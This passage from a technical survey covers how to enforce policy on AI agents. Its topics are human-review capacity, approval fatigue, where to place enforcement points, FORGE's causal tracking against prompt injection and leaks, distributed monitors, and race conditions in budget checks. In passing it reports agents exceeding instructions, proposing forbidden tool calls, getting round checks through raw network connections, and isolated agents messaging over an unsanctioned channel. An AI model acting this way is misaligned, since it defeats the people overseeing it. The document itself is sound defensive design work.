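$\mathcal{B}$ determines whether an action is allowed, forbidden or in need of review. $\mathcal{K}$ lists which components may do which tasks, $\Pi$ selects the next step, $\mathcal{E}$ defines the record of each step, and $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of mandatory checks. $\mathcal{H}$ covers the human side, specifying the accountable role, its credentials and veto rights, the response deadline, measures of capacity such as queue length, and the person responsible for a safe fallback. An action can go ahead only if every applicable check passes. An unknown result counts as a failure, and a good score elsewhere can't offset it.

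In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order, but the patient's medication list is out of date, so a context check fails and the agent has to refresh the list. The supervision check then requires a clinician with the right credentials who can respond within the limits on queue length and time. The next step is therefore to escalate, even though every tool call so far may have been permissible. If the clinician approves, the system repeats the mandatory checks before it releases the order. If no qualified clinician can answer in time, the contract requires the system to defer the order or stop, and never to treat silence as approval.

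The system checks capacity when it requests the review, so an approval stays valid if the clinician then goes off duty. Deferral can also cause harm. Zabolotnii mentions delayed care and denied service, and stopping the software does not protect a patient who needs the medicine tonight. Someone must therefore be responsible for the fallback, such as an on-call doctor who can write the order by hand.

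Zabolotnii presents the contract as the minimum content of a policy, not as a deployed system, and there is little evidence about the capacity rule. The full model made the expected decision in all 18 hand-written scenarios, while a version that assumed reviewers were always available did so in 16. This is a consistency check, since Zabolotnii wrote both the rules and the scenarios. In a later test with 24 synthetic episodes, the system never had to defer an action because no reviewer was available.

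### How many reviewers the agents need

Suppose that a company runs 30 agents, each taking 40 actions an hour, and that its policy escalates 2% of actions. The number of reviews is

$$30 \times 40 \times 0.02 = 24 \text{ an hour}.$$

If a review takes five minutes on average, one reviewer can complete 12 an hour. Two reviewers could keep up with 24 requests an hour only by working without a pause. Because requests arrive irregularly, the reviewers will sometimes have nothing to do, and they can never make up the lost time. The queue therefore has no steady state, and waiting times grow without limit. Three reviewers would be busy two thirds of the time, and their queue would be stable.

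Besanson uses a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait before a review starts:

$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of requests an hour, $\mu$ the number of reviews that one reviewer can complete in an hour, $c$ the number of reviewers and $P_{\text{wait}}$ the probability that a new request has to wait. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that review times vary widely. With three reviewers and 24 requests an hour, $P_{\text{wait}}$ is 4/9 and the average wait is about 2.2 minutes. The same model gives the share of requests that have no decision after Besanson's 600 seconds, if none leaves the queue early:

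| Actions escalated | Reviews an hour | Three reviewers busy | Average wait | No decision after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 | 67% | 2.2 min | 26% |
| 2.5% | 30 | 83% | 7.0 min | 46% |
| 2.8% | 33.6 | 93% | 22 min | 72% |
| 3% | 36 | 100% | no steady state | – |

Increasing the escalation rate from 2% to 2.5% more than triples the wait. At 4%, four reviewers would be fully occupied, so the company would need at least five. Reviewing every action would fully occupy 100 people.

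Under Besanson's test, a queue is adequate if the average wait does not exceed the time within which somebody can still undo the action. This test is too lenient. At 2%, the average wait is well below ten minutes, but about a quarter of requests still miss that limit, partly because the review itself takes time. The share would be smaller if every review took close to five minutes, and larger if many agents escalated at once, for example because a major supplier had changed its bank details. The test also doesn't quite fit a suspended payment, which nobody needs to undo, so the relevant limit is how long the payment can wait.

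If the system refuses requests at the deadline, overload appears as refused work. Reviewers may also respond to a long queue by reading faster. At three minutes a review, three people could handle 60 requests an hour, and the queue would not show the overload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on total review time in each period, so that overload forces an open decision about which cases get attention instead of lowering the quality of review unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

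### How carefully people review

People may spend far less than five minutes on a review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or 8 seconds each, and approved 40% of the unrequested actions. Some of these approvals may reflect a real preference, since 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approved a public post about the trip.

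Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are higher. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in an August 2026 post it reported 97%. Neither figure shows that people approve too much, because most commands are safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on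 their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both.

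Users who stop approving each action can still oversee an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting the agent can work for edits that a user can reverse, but not for a payment that has already been made.

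Medicine has a longer record of similar problems. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that it interacts with another one, and the doctor can override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that 92,272 orders at one hospital produced 7,098 alerts, and that doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a median override rate of 87% across health systems, with a range of 49% to 96%.

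Many of these overrides were probably correct. At a medical centre described in the same review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of them had no clinical significance. But overriding can become automatic. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that clinicians who get used to false alarms may overlook a true one.

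Clinicians seem to accept more specific alerts more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% of the others. They seem to have overridden alerts more out of judgement than fatigue, although the figures don't show which overrides were right.

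A company therefore can't judge its reviewers from approval rates alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and then planting seriously wrong proposals among the real ones. The system blocks the planted actions before they take effect, so the test is safe even if a reviewer approves one.

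### Escalating less often

If people pay less attention with each prompt, the obvious remedy is to send them fewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that refuses some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The setting matters too. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that an action acceptable in a simulation may need approval when a robot works near people.

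In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, the 30 agents would produce about 10 reviews an hour instead of 24, and two reviewers would be busy 40% of the time. The estimate relies on a model's classification of the calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so a purchasing team would probably have a higher share of irreversible ones.

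There is also some evidence that selective review catches more than blanket oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which targeted escalation improved the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, with the same low rate of false alarms. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new system more readily.

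Yan's results are less encouraging. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the participants. This group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and received 10.9 prompts on average, but blocked only about 40%. These participants approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. They may have assumed that these actions had already passed a check, though the study didn't test this. A day of 18 actions is too short to show much fatigue, so the benefit of fewer prompts may only appear over longer periods.

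The main objection to escalating by risk is that a person never sees a dangerous action that the filter misclassifies as safe. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions. If a filter with that miss rate sends the remaining 83% to a reviewer who catches a share $h$ of them, it does better than the blanket review in Anthropic's experiment only if

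$$0.83\,h > 0.136, \quad \text{or } h > 16\%.$$

The testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, so reviewing fewer cases with the same care would achieve almost nothing. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the benefit has to come from better evidence and more time for each case, or from letting the filter's refusal stand unless a reviewer overturns it. Auto mode does the latter. After a block, the agent first looks for a safer route. The system turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available.

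Asking people to approve plans instead of single actions might also make them more attentive, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. But they may be rejecting plans because they prefer a different solution, not because they have noticed a danger. An approved plan doesn't set the exact arguments of each later call, so the policy layer would still have to check every payment against the plan and escalate any that the plan doesn't clearly cover.

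A company can look for the filter's mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the actions it allowed. Reviewing 1% of them would add about 12 reviews an hour, for a total of roughly 22, which is still below the original 24. No agent has to wait for these reviews, because the actions have already taken effect. But if one in 1,000 of the allowed actions were harmful, the reviewers would see only about one every ten working days, and they might not recognise it.

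## Placing checks across many agents and services

A company with 30 agents has many paths to protect, because the agents use payment services, mailboxes and databases and also send one another messages and tasks. Complete mediation requires an enforcement point on each of these paths. A policy mesh is a set of enforcement points that sit on the paths between agents, tools and services and get their rules from a common source.

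The policy mesh is modeled on the service mesh, which companies use to run applications made up of many small programs that call one another over a network. Each program has a proxy that carries its incoming and outgoing traffic. The proxies encrypt messages, check the caller's identity and retry failed calls, so the programs need no code for these jobs. Together the proxies form the data plane. A separate control plane distributes routes and rules to them, so an operator can change a rule there for every proxy without changing the programs.

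A service mesh can't simply replace a policy layer for agents, because its proxies mostly control which programs may call which others. Such a proxy can detect that a purchasing agent is calling the payment service, but not that the supplier is new. The enforcement points of a policy mesh therefore have to read the tool call itself.

The word "mesh" has no standard meaning, so a product's name does not show whether it can block an action such as a payment. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, use "agent mesh" for the layer that checks interactions. In Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Agent Mesh is a package for identity and secure messaging, and a different package checks actions. Talukdar (2025), in *AI Agentic Mesh*, uses the term for the network of agents itself. Other designs have the same structure but don't use the word. *Fortifying the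 Agentic Web* (2025), for example, combines central policy management with enforcement points throughout the agents' environment.

### Four places for an enforcement point

| Placement | What it sees | What can go around it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | The call, the conversation and the agent's earlier steps | Code that opens its own network connection or alters the check | Often below a millisecond |
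| A proxy beside the agent | One agent's network traffic | Actions on the same machine, such as deleting a local file | A short hop within the machine |
| A shared gateway | Calls from many agents to the services behind it | Any direct route to one of those services | A trip across the network, plus any queue |
| The tool provider | Every request to that tool, and the tool's own data | A different tool with the same effect | Almost none, since the request goes there anyway |

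Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, a preprint from Ond Holdings, ranks ways of attaching checks by how deeply they can intervene. Code inside the agent's program and hooks that run before each tool use rank as strong, gateways as moderate, and observers that receive a report afterwards as weak. The ranking reflects how close a check is to the action, but closer checks also tend to be easier to tamper with. An agent that can write and run code may be able to switch off a check in its own process, but it can't easily alter a gateway on another machine.

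Wang also proposes recording with each approval whether it could have stopped the action. Otherwise, if an observer imported a note after a payment, an auditor might mistake it for evidence that somebody had authorised the payment beforehand.

Delay is rarely a good reason to choose one placement over another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the decision point and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent. At 0.72 milliseconds each, 26 checks add about 19 milliseconds to a task. If each check instead required a 40-millisecond round trip to a gateway, the total would be about one second, while the paper's customer-service tasks took about a minute each.

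The information available at each point matters more. A gateway receives the arguments of a payment, but unless the agent's program also sends it the conversation, it can't determine whether the bank details came from the user or from a suspicious e-mail. It may also be unable to determine the payment's result. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) points out that in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a reply without an error flag shows only that the exchange worked, not what changed in the target system. The payment provider knows what changed, but it doesn't know the team's budget limit unless the company can store that limit with the provider.

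Most companies will therefore need checks in at least two places. A sensible pair is a check inside the agent's process, which supplies the context, and a gateway that alone holds the passwords. FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the agent never needs to hold the credential. An agent that bypasses the gateway then cannot log in to the payment service.

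### The agent mesh and the orchestrator

Luo and Leon-Garcia describe an application as a graph whose nodes are agents, tools, data sources and points of human review. A specification file lists the nodes and sets limits, which two components apply. These limits include which tools each agent may use, which actions need a person's approval, how many helpers an agent may start and how much a task may cost.

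The agent mesh decides on each interaction as it happens. It can use the proposed interaction and a small amount of local state, such as whether an approval already covers the action, how long the delegation chain is and how much of the budget is left. The orchestrator makes decisions that need the history of several agents or that change the graph. It can move a task to another agent after a failure, start a new agent, adjust permissions, or ask a person about rising costs.

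If the orchestrator is itself a language model, an attacker could try to manipulate it into granting permissions. Luo and Leon-Garcia therefore place a deterministic monitor between the orchestrator and the running application. The monitor compares every requested change with the specification file, which the orchestrator is not allowed to edit. In the purchasing example, the orchestrator could start a third purchasing agent if the file allows three, but it could not raise the daily budget to 20 credits.

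The ANR prototype ran three scenarios 50 times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents' model. In half the runs, every agent saw the descriptions of all tools, including those it had no permission to use.

| | Research assistant | Emergency response | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked tool calls per run | 16.8 | 26.0 | 32.2 |
| Human reviews per run | 1.3 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Forbidden proposals, ordinary runs | 2 | 7 | 7 |
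| Forbidden proposals, all tools visible | 56 | 45 | 86 |
| Forbidden actions carried out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A working gate produces the zeros in the last row by design, and Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present the figures as a security evaluation. The rise in forbidden proposals from 16 to 187 is more informative, and suggests that a company should hide tools from agents that aren't allowed to use them, as well as block the calls, because each refused call takes time.

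A script approved every request for human review. The runs therefore show that the mesh can pause an action, pass it on for review and record the answer, but not whether a person would have answered well or in time. At five minutes each, the 9.3 reviews per run in the supply-chain scenario would take real reviewers about 46 minutes.

The prototype also ran in a single process, so it did not test the communication between machines that makes a mesh difficult. Luo and Leon-Garcia leave open whether the mesh should consist of framework hooks, a message broker, gateways or some other form of inline check.

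### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. Its policy engine intercepts an agent's actions before they run, and it accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or a simpler YAML-based format. It attaches to existing extension points in popular agent frameworks, so developers don't need to rewrite their agents. In the examples that Microsoft (2026) published a month later, the engine runs inside the agent's own process. Separate packages give each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, and provide an emergency stop switch.

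Microsoft claims that at least 99% of the engine's decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds. The engine is stateless, which Microsoft says made it easy to run many copies side by side. Like Cedar and Rego, it relies on another component to supply running totals, such as the day's spending, and to keep them correct while several agents spend at once.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* also states that the toolkit does not connect individually allowed actions that together form a malicious workflow, or detect injected instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. The earlier launch announcement, however, described the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on a list by the security organisation OWASP, which includes the hijacking of an agent's goal. The limitations document is more useful to a company deciding what else it needs.

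Microsoft has since added the Agent Control Specification, a portable file that defines where, when and how an agent's policies apply, regardless of the framework or policy engine. Microsoft says that rules for agents otherwise end up scattered across prompts, framework callbacks, application code, content classifiers and policy engines. The file would be the common source of rules in a policy mesh, but it doesn't give the enforcement points the shared memory that some rules need.

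### A rule that no single check can enforce

Suppose three agents help a company prepare for a negotiation. A reader agent opens a confidential file that gives the highest price the company will pay, and passes the text to a summariser agent. The summariser writes a short briefing and sends it to a mailer agent, which emails it to the supplier. The company forbids its agents from sending the content of confidential files outside the company.

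Each check passes on its own. The reader has permission to open the file, the summariser only exchanges internal messages, and the mailer may write to suppliers. The e-mail contains no file name or secrecy marking, only a remark that the company could go up to 8 credits, so a filter that looks for such markings would let it through.

An obvious remedy is to merge the logs of all agents into one, sorted by time. Suppose that a fourth agent, the buyer, is meanwhile ordering paper from someone else:

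| Event | What happens | Direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reader opens the confidential price file | – |
| 2 | The buyer opens a public paper catalogue | – |
| 3 | The reader sends the text to the summariser | 1 |
| 4 | The summariser sends the briefing to the mailer | 3 |
| 5 | The buyer e-mails an order for paper | 2 |
| 6 | The mailer e-mails the briefing to the supplier | 4 |

A rule for the merged log could forbid all outside e-mails after any agent has opened a confidential file. This would stop the leak at event 6, but also the harmless order at event 5. With 30 agents, one of them will nearly always have opened a confidential file, so the rule would block nearly all outside e-mails. If the rule covered only the agent that opened the file, both e-mails would pass. The rule needs the information in the last column, which a log sorted by time doesn't contain.

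A merged log may list events in the wrong order because each machine timestamps them with its own clock. If the mailer's clock is a few seconds behind, the log can show its e-mail as sent before the reader opened the file, and a check that depends on that order would miss the violation.

### How FORGE tracks causes

FORGE records which events may have influenced which others. Palumbo and colleagues adapt the "happens-before" relation that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978, which does not rely on clocks. One event happens before another if a chain of steps of the following kinds connects them:

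- The same agent or service produced both events, one after the other.
- An agent received a message and then produced the later event.
- A tool call led to a result, or an agent used that result in the later event.

Two events are concurrent if no such chain connects them, whatever their timestamps. In the example, event 1 happens before event 6, but events 1 and 5 are concurrent.

FORGE stores this information as a graph. Whenever a model produces a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the history that the model had received. Policy authors write rules about the graph in Datalog, a language for database queries. The company's rule needs three lines:

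```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event carries a secret if it is a sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret. FORGE refuses any action that sends something outside and carries a secret. The second line is recursive because it defines `HasSecret` in terms of itself. The engine applies it repeatedly, so the label spreads from event 1 to events 3, 4 and 6, but not to event 5. The recursive rule works for any number of steps, whereas a rule written for exactly two intermediate steps would fail if the company added a translator between the summariser and the mailer.

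Palumbo and colleagues use a narrower version against prompt injection. It blocks an outside e-mail only if the e-mail depends on both secret data and untrusted input, such as a document from a vendor. It would therefore allow an e-mail that revealed the price limit if no untrusted text had influenced it, so a company worried about ordinary mistakes needs the broader version.

The broader rule is strict because the arrows show possible influence. If the mailer later e-mails the supplier to ask about its opening hours, FORGE will block that message too, because the briefing is still in the mailer's history. The company could start the mailer with an empty history for each task, or let a person release such messages.

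Missing information can have the opposite effect, because Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false. If nobody has labelled the price file as sensitive, the rule above will not block the e-mail. A rule that refuses every outside e-mail unless all the files behind it are labelled "public" is safer, because a missing label then leads to a refusal.

The decision point must also wait until the graph covers the history of the request it is deciding. FORGE numbers each update to the graph, and each decision request includes the number of the update that covers its history. An evaluator whose copy of the graph is behind that number waits for the missing updates. This protection can fail when a single function starts several tasks in parallel, because one of them may send a message before FORGE has registered it.

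### What FORGE's tests found

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on very different tasks:

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which secret data leaked (of 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Unauthorised queries by a team of agents, in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Successful prompt injections on AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
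| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The second row comes from the test closest to the problem of the negotiating agents. It used MALADE, a system of five specialised agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. The rule was that an agent could query the US drug-label database only after a supervisor had approved that agent in its current session, and on behalf of a user with the right role. All 15 trials broke this rule without FORGE, and none did with it. The system gave the correct answer in every trial under both conditions.

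The agents did not learn to request approval before querying, however. FORGE blocked 40 queries in its 15 trials, and each time the agent requested approval and tried again. These extra steps raised the average running time from 59 to 67 seconds. Four of the paper's seven authors had also worked on MALADE, so this is not yet evidence of how easily FORGE fits into a system built by other people.

The customer-service results come from τ²-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the agents. Both groups had the written policy in the prompt. On the airline tasks, FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model. Success in those combinations rose by 31 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement, though Gemini's airline score fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. Im's gates, which relied on a language model instead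 of exact rules, had shown no clear benefit on the same benchmark. Palumbo and colleagues had to translate each domain's policy into Datalog, and a company would have to do the same for its own policies.

FORGE did much worse on ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, where the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without FORGE. The paper emphasises that this was still far better than under a stricter published policy, which let the agent complete only 33% of ordinary tasks. But a simpler defence, in which a model chooses a short list of permitted tools based on the user's request, looks competitive. With it, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73% of ordinary tasks. A company would have to decide whether using FORGE to prevent the remaining attacks is worth an 11-point drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed.

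Overhead depended mostly on how often FORGE blocked something. Airline tasks took about 5% longer on average, and retail tasks took no extra time. In the test with leaked secrets, the average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the rules. The agents spent much of the extra time responding to refusals.

### Influence that leaves no arrow

FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action takes effect if it intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence. It attaches to the tool calls of several agent frameworks and to two common libraries for web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses both. The few attacks that still fully succeeded on AgentDojo used the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in that test.

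Shared memory can also carry information between people or agents who never exchange a message. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that serves several people over different messaging channels. Each person has a separate conversation, but all the conversations draw on one memory, so the assistant may repeat to one person what another told it. FORGE could block such disclosures because Palumbo and colleagues knew about the memory and wrote rules for it.

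Nobody can write a rule for a channel they don't know about. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages over an unsanctioned channel. If the reader and the mailer had such a channel, event 6 would appear unrelated to event 1, and FORGE would allow the e-mail.

Where hidden channels are a serious concern, the company could treat a group of agents as a single agent. Once any member has opened a confidential file, every outside message from the group needs human review. This brings back the false blocks of the merged log, so it is practical only for small groups. It also doesn't help if an agent can send the message through a path that has no enforcement point.

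### Combining rules from several owners

A common source of rules may contain rules by several departments. Suppose that an agent wants to pay 3 credits to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. The finance department permits payments of up to 5 credits. The security department refuses payments to recently changed accounts. The legal department has no rule for this case. The outcome depends on how the decision point combines the answers:

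| Method | Principle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | One refusal is enough to block | Refuse |
| Permit overrides | One permission is enough to allow | Allow |
| First applicable | The first rule in a fixed order decides | Allow if finance comes first, refuse if security does |
| Unanimity | Every owner has to permit | Refuse |

Under unanimity, the payment would fail even if security agreed, because the legal department hasn't permitted it. This handles new kinds of action safely, but it creates work for departments that have no interest in most payments. FORGE lets a refusal override a permission and applies a default set by the company when no rule produces a decision. With a default of "allow", an action that the rule writers did not foresee needs nobody's permission.

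Letting refusals override permissions gives every department a veto. That suits payments, but one department's careless rule can stop the work of all the others. The company can reduce this risk by limiting which actions each department's rules may cover, or by writing explicit exceptions such as AgenticRei's named priorities.

Where checks are placed limits how a company can resolve conflicts between rules. If a payment has to pass the finance department's proxy and then the security department's gateway, either can block it even if the other allows it. With independent enforcement points in a row, a refusal therefore always overrides a permission. If the company wants one department to be able to grant an exception to another's rule, the same decision point has to evaluate both rules, or the second enforcement point has to recognise the exception.

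Departments can also affect one another's rules through shared definitions. Suppose security writes, "Refuse any payment to a changed account that has no approval." Purchasing then adds a rule that an e-mail from any team leader counts as approval. The two rules don't contradict each other, but purchasing has weakened security's rule without editing it. Palumbo and colleagues note that software can search Datalog policies for contradictions and redundant rules before anyone installs them, though not always completely. A search for contradictions would miss this case, so each department should control the definitions its refusals depend on.

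### Monitors that each see only a part

Different kinds of rule may need different monitors. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a military agent that arranges medical flights. The agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition. Then it requests the crossing. One monitor tracks locations, another the order of events, and a third the meaning of texts. No single monitor's output justifies refusing the crossing, but the combined outputs can show that a marked medical aircraft is about to carry ammunition across the line.

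In the simulations, the three monitors together stopped every attack with no false alarms, while any one or two of them let a substantial share of attacks succeed. Their verdicts can take four values instead of two, so a monitor with inconclusive evidence can't issue a definite refusal. However, all three monitors read the same complete record of events. The problem is harder when each monitor has access only to events in its own part of the system and no component collects the full record.

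Bauer and Falcone studied that case in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2012). Each component has a monitor that observes only local events, and the monitors pass partly evaluated rules to one another. Suppose the company forbids payments while an audit is open. The monitor at the payment service detects a payment at step 5 but has no data on audits. It reduces the rule to the condition that no audit was open at step 5 and sends this to the monitor at the audit office, which can check it.

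The monitors reach the right verdict without a central log, and in most of Bauer and Falcone's experiments they needed fewer messages than a central log would have. But the verdict can be late by up to one step per monitor. That delay is acceptable for detecting a violation, but a gate that may have to block the payment must hold it until the verdict arrives.

Bauer and Falcone assume that the components work in step and that messages arrive on time. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers dropped these assumptions in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring in Distributed Systems* (2014). Their monitors run at different speeds and may crash, so none can safely wait for another. They proved that for some rules, no set of monitors can give a reliable combined verdict if each may answer only yes or no. The number of possible answers a rule requires can grow with the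 number of monitors.

Suppose an order must have exactly two signatures, and one monitor reports "compliant" while another reports "violation". The violation report may come from a monitor that saw only the first signature, in which case the order is fine, or from one that saw a third, in which case it isn't. The two reports are the same in both cases, and nobody knows which monitor saw more signatures. If the monitors also reported how many they had seen, the highest number would settle the question. A spending limit of 10 credits without refunds is simpler, because the total can't fall after passing the limit, so a single correct report of a violation is enough.

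## Decisions that rest on stale state

One correct report is enough to prove that the team has exceeded its limit, but by then the money is gone. A gate is supposed to prevent the overspending, and it can fail to do so even if every check it makes is correct. Suppose that the team has spent 9 of today's 10 credits, and both purchasing agents propose a payment of 1 credit at almost the same moment:

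| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allow | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allow | 9 |
| 3 | Pays 1 credit | | 10 |
| 4 | | Pays 1 credit | 11 |

Both checks applied the right rule to the right figure, but the decision on agent 2's payment went out of date at step 3 and the payment went ahead anyway. This is stale authorization, acting on an allow decision after the policy state that justified it has changed.

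Databases have long had ways to keep simultaneous operations from interfering with each other, but these usually detect conflicts between operations that touch the same data. Here, agent 1 and agent 2 pay from different accounts. Even if both payments update a shared spending total, the database correctly raises it from 9 to 10 and then to 11. The conflict exists only because of the budget rule. Peng and Wu call this a policy-induced conflict: one operation changes a fact that the policy check for another operation has read.

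A common way of connecting a decision point can lead to decisions based on stale state. The application looks up the team's spending, sends the figure with the request, receives a decision and then pays. The decision point has no control over account activity, so the figure can change before the payment is made. Faster steps shorten the time between lookup and payment but don't eliminate it. Agents tend to lengthen it, because a model may spend seconds on its next step and a manager may take hours to approve a payment.

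### A standard for concurrent decisions

Peng and Wu define correct behaviour by comparison with a system that handles one request at a time. Number the requests in some order. Let $S_i$ be the policy state just before request $r_i$, $Q$ the function that looks up the facts the policy needs, $P$ the policy and $E$ the effect of the action. Then

$$d_i = P\big(r_i,\, Q(S_i, r_i)\big), \qquad
S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E(S_i, r_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow}\\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny.}\end{cases}$$

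A concurrent run has policy-state serializability if handling its requests one at a time, in some order, would give the same decisions, effects and final policy state. If one request finished before another began, it must also come first in that order.

The race fails this test because neither order allows both payments. If agent 1 goes first, agent 2's check reads 10 credits and the policy forbids its payment. If agent 2 goes first, the policy forbids agent 1's payment.

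The definition also covers refusals, so a gate that refused every payment would fail. The condition on real time matters mainly to auditors. If the team spent its tenth credit at 14:00, nobody can justify a payment requested at 15:00 by treating it as earlier. A payment waiting for a manager isn't part of the order until someone or something settles it, so the definition doesn't guarantee that an approved payment will go through.

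### What the guarantee depends on

Peng and Wu prove that their prototype's design, MasuGate, achieves policy-state serializability under three conditions. Policies must be simple programs without loops or side effects, which read facts only through registered lookups. Every fact must belong to a named scope, such as `team-budget:purchasing`, and each operation must declare all the scopes that it touches:

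$$R^P_i \cup R^E_i \cup W^E_i \subseteq \text{scopes}_i .$$

The policy check reads $R^P_i$, and the action reads $R^E_i$ and writes $W^E_i$. When two operations share a scope, the system must run them one after the other, reserve capacity for them, or confirm that the facts behind each decision still hold before the operation takes effect.

The proof places each operation in the order at the moment when an allowed action takes effect or the system records a refusal. If another action could have changed a fact that a decision relied on, the second condition requires the two operations to share a scope. The third condition ensures that the system detects any such change made between the check and the operation's place in the order. The decision therefore matches the policy state at that point.

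The condition on scopes is the easiest to break by accident. MasuGate can reject a lookup that has no declared scope, but it can't detect an incomplete declaration. If a developer adds a function for bank fees and forgets that fees count towards the team's budget, MasuGate won't coordinate the fees with the payments, and the race will return. Declaring too many scopes is safe but makes unrelated operations wait for each other.

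### Five ways to close the gap

The crudest remedy is one global lock. The policy layer takes the lock before it checks agent 1's payment and releases it after the payment is made. Agent 2's check then runs with 10 credits already recorded as spent, and the policy layer refuses the payment. But a payment by the marketing team also has to wait, even though that team has its own budget. If agent 1's payment needs a manager's approval, every other payment in the company is held up until the manager responds.

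A programmer could instead write the budget check into the payment code and run both as a single database transaction. In its strictest mode, the database then guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order. This works well for a fixed rule and a single database, but it makes the rule part of the trusted code. Peng and Wu compared this approach with MasuGate on five policy changes, such as adding a limit for each agent or replacing a one-day window with a seven-day one. Each approach needed 22 changed lines in total. All 22 were in trusted code in the hand-written version, compared with 4 in MasuGate, where the other 18 were in the policy text.

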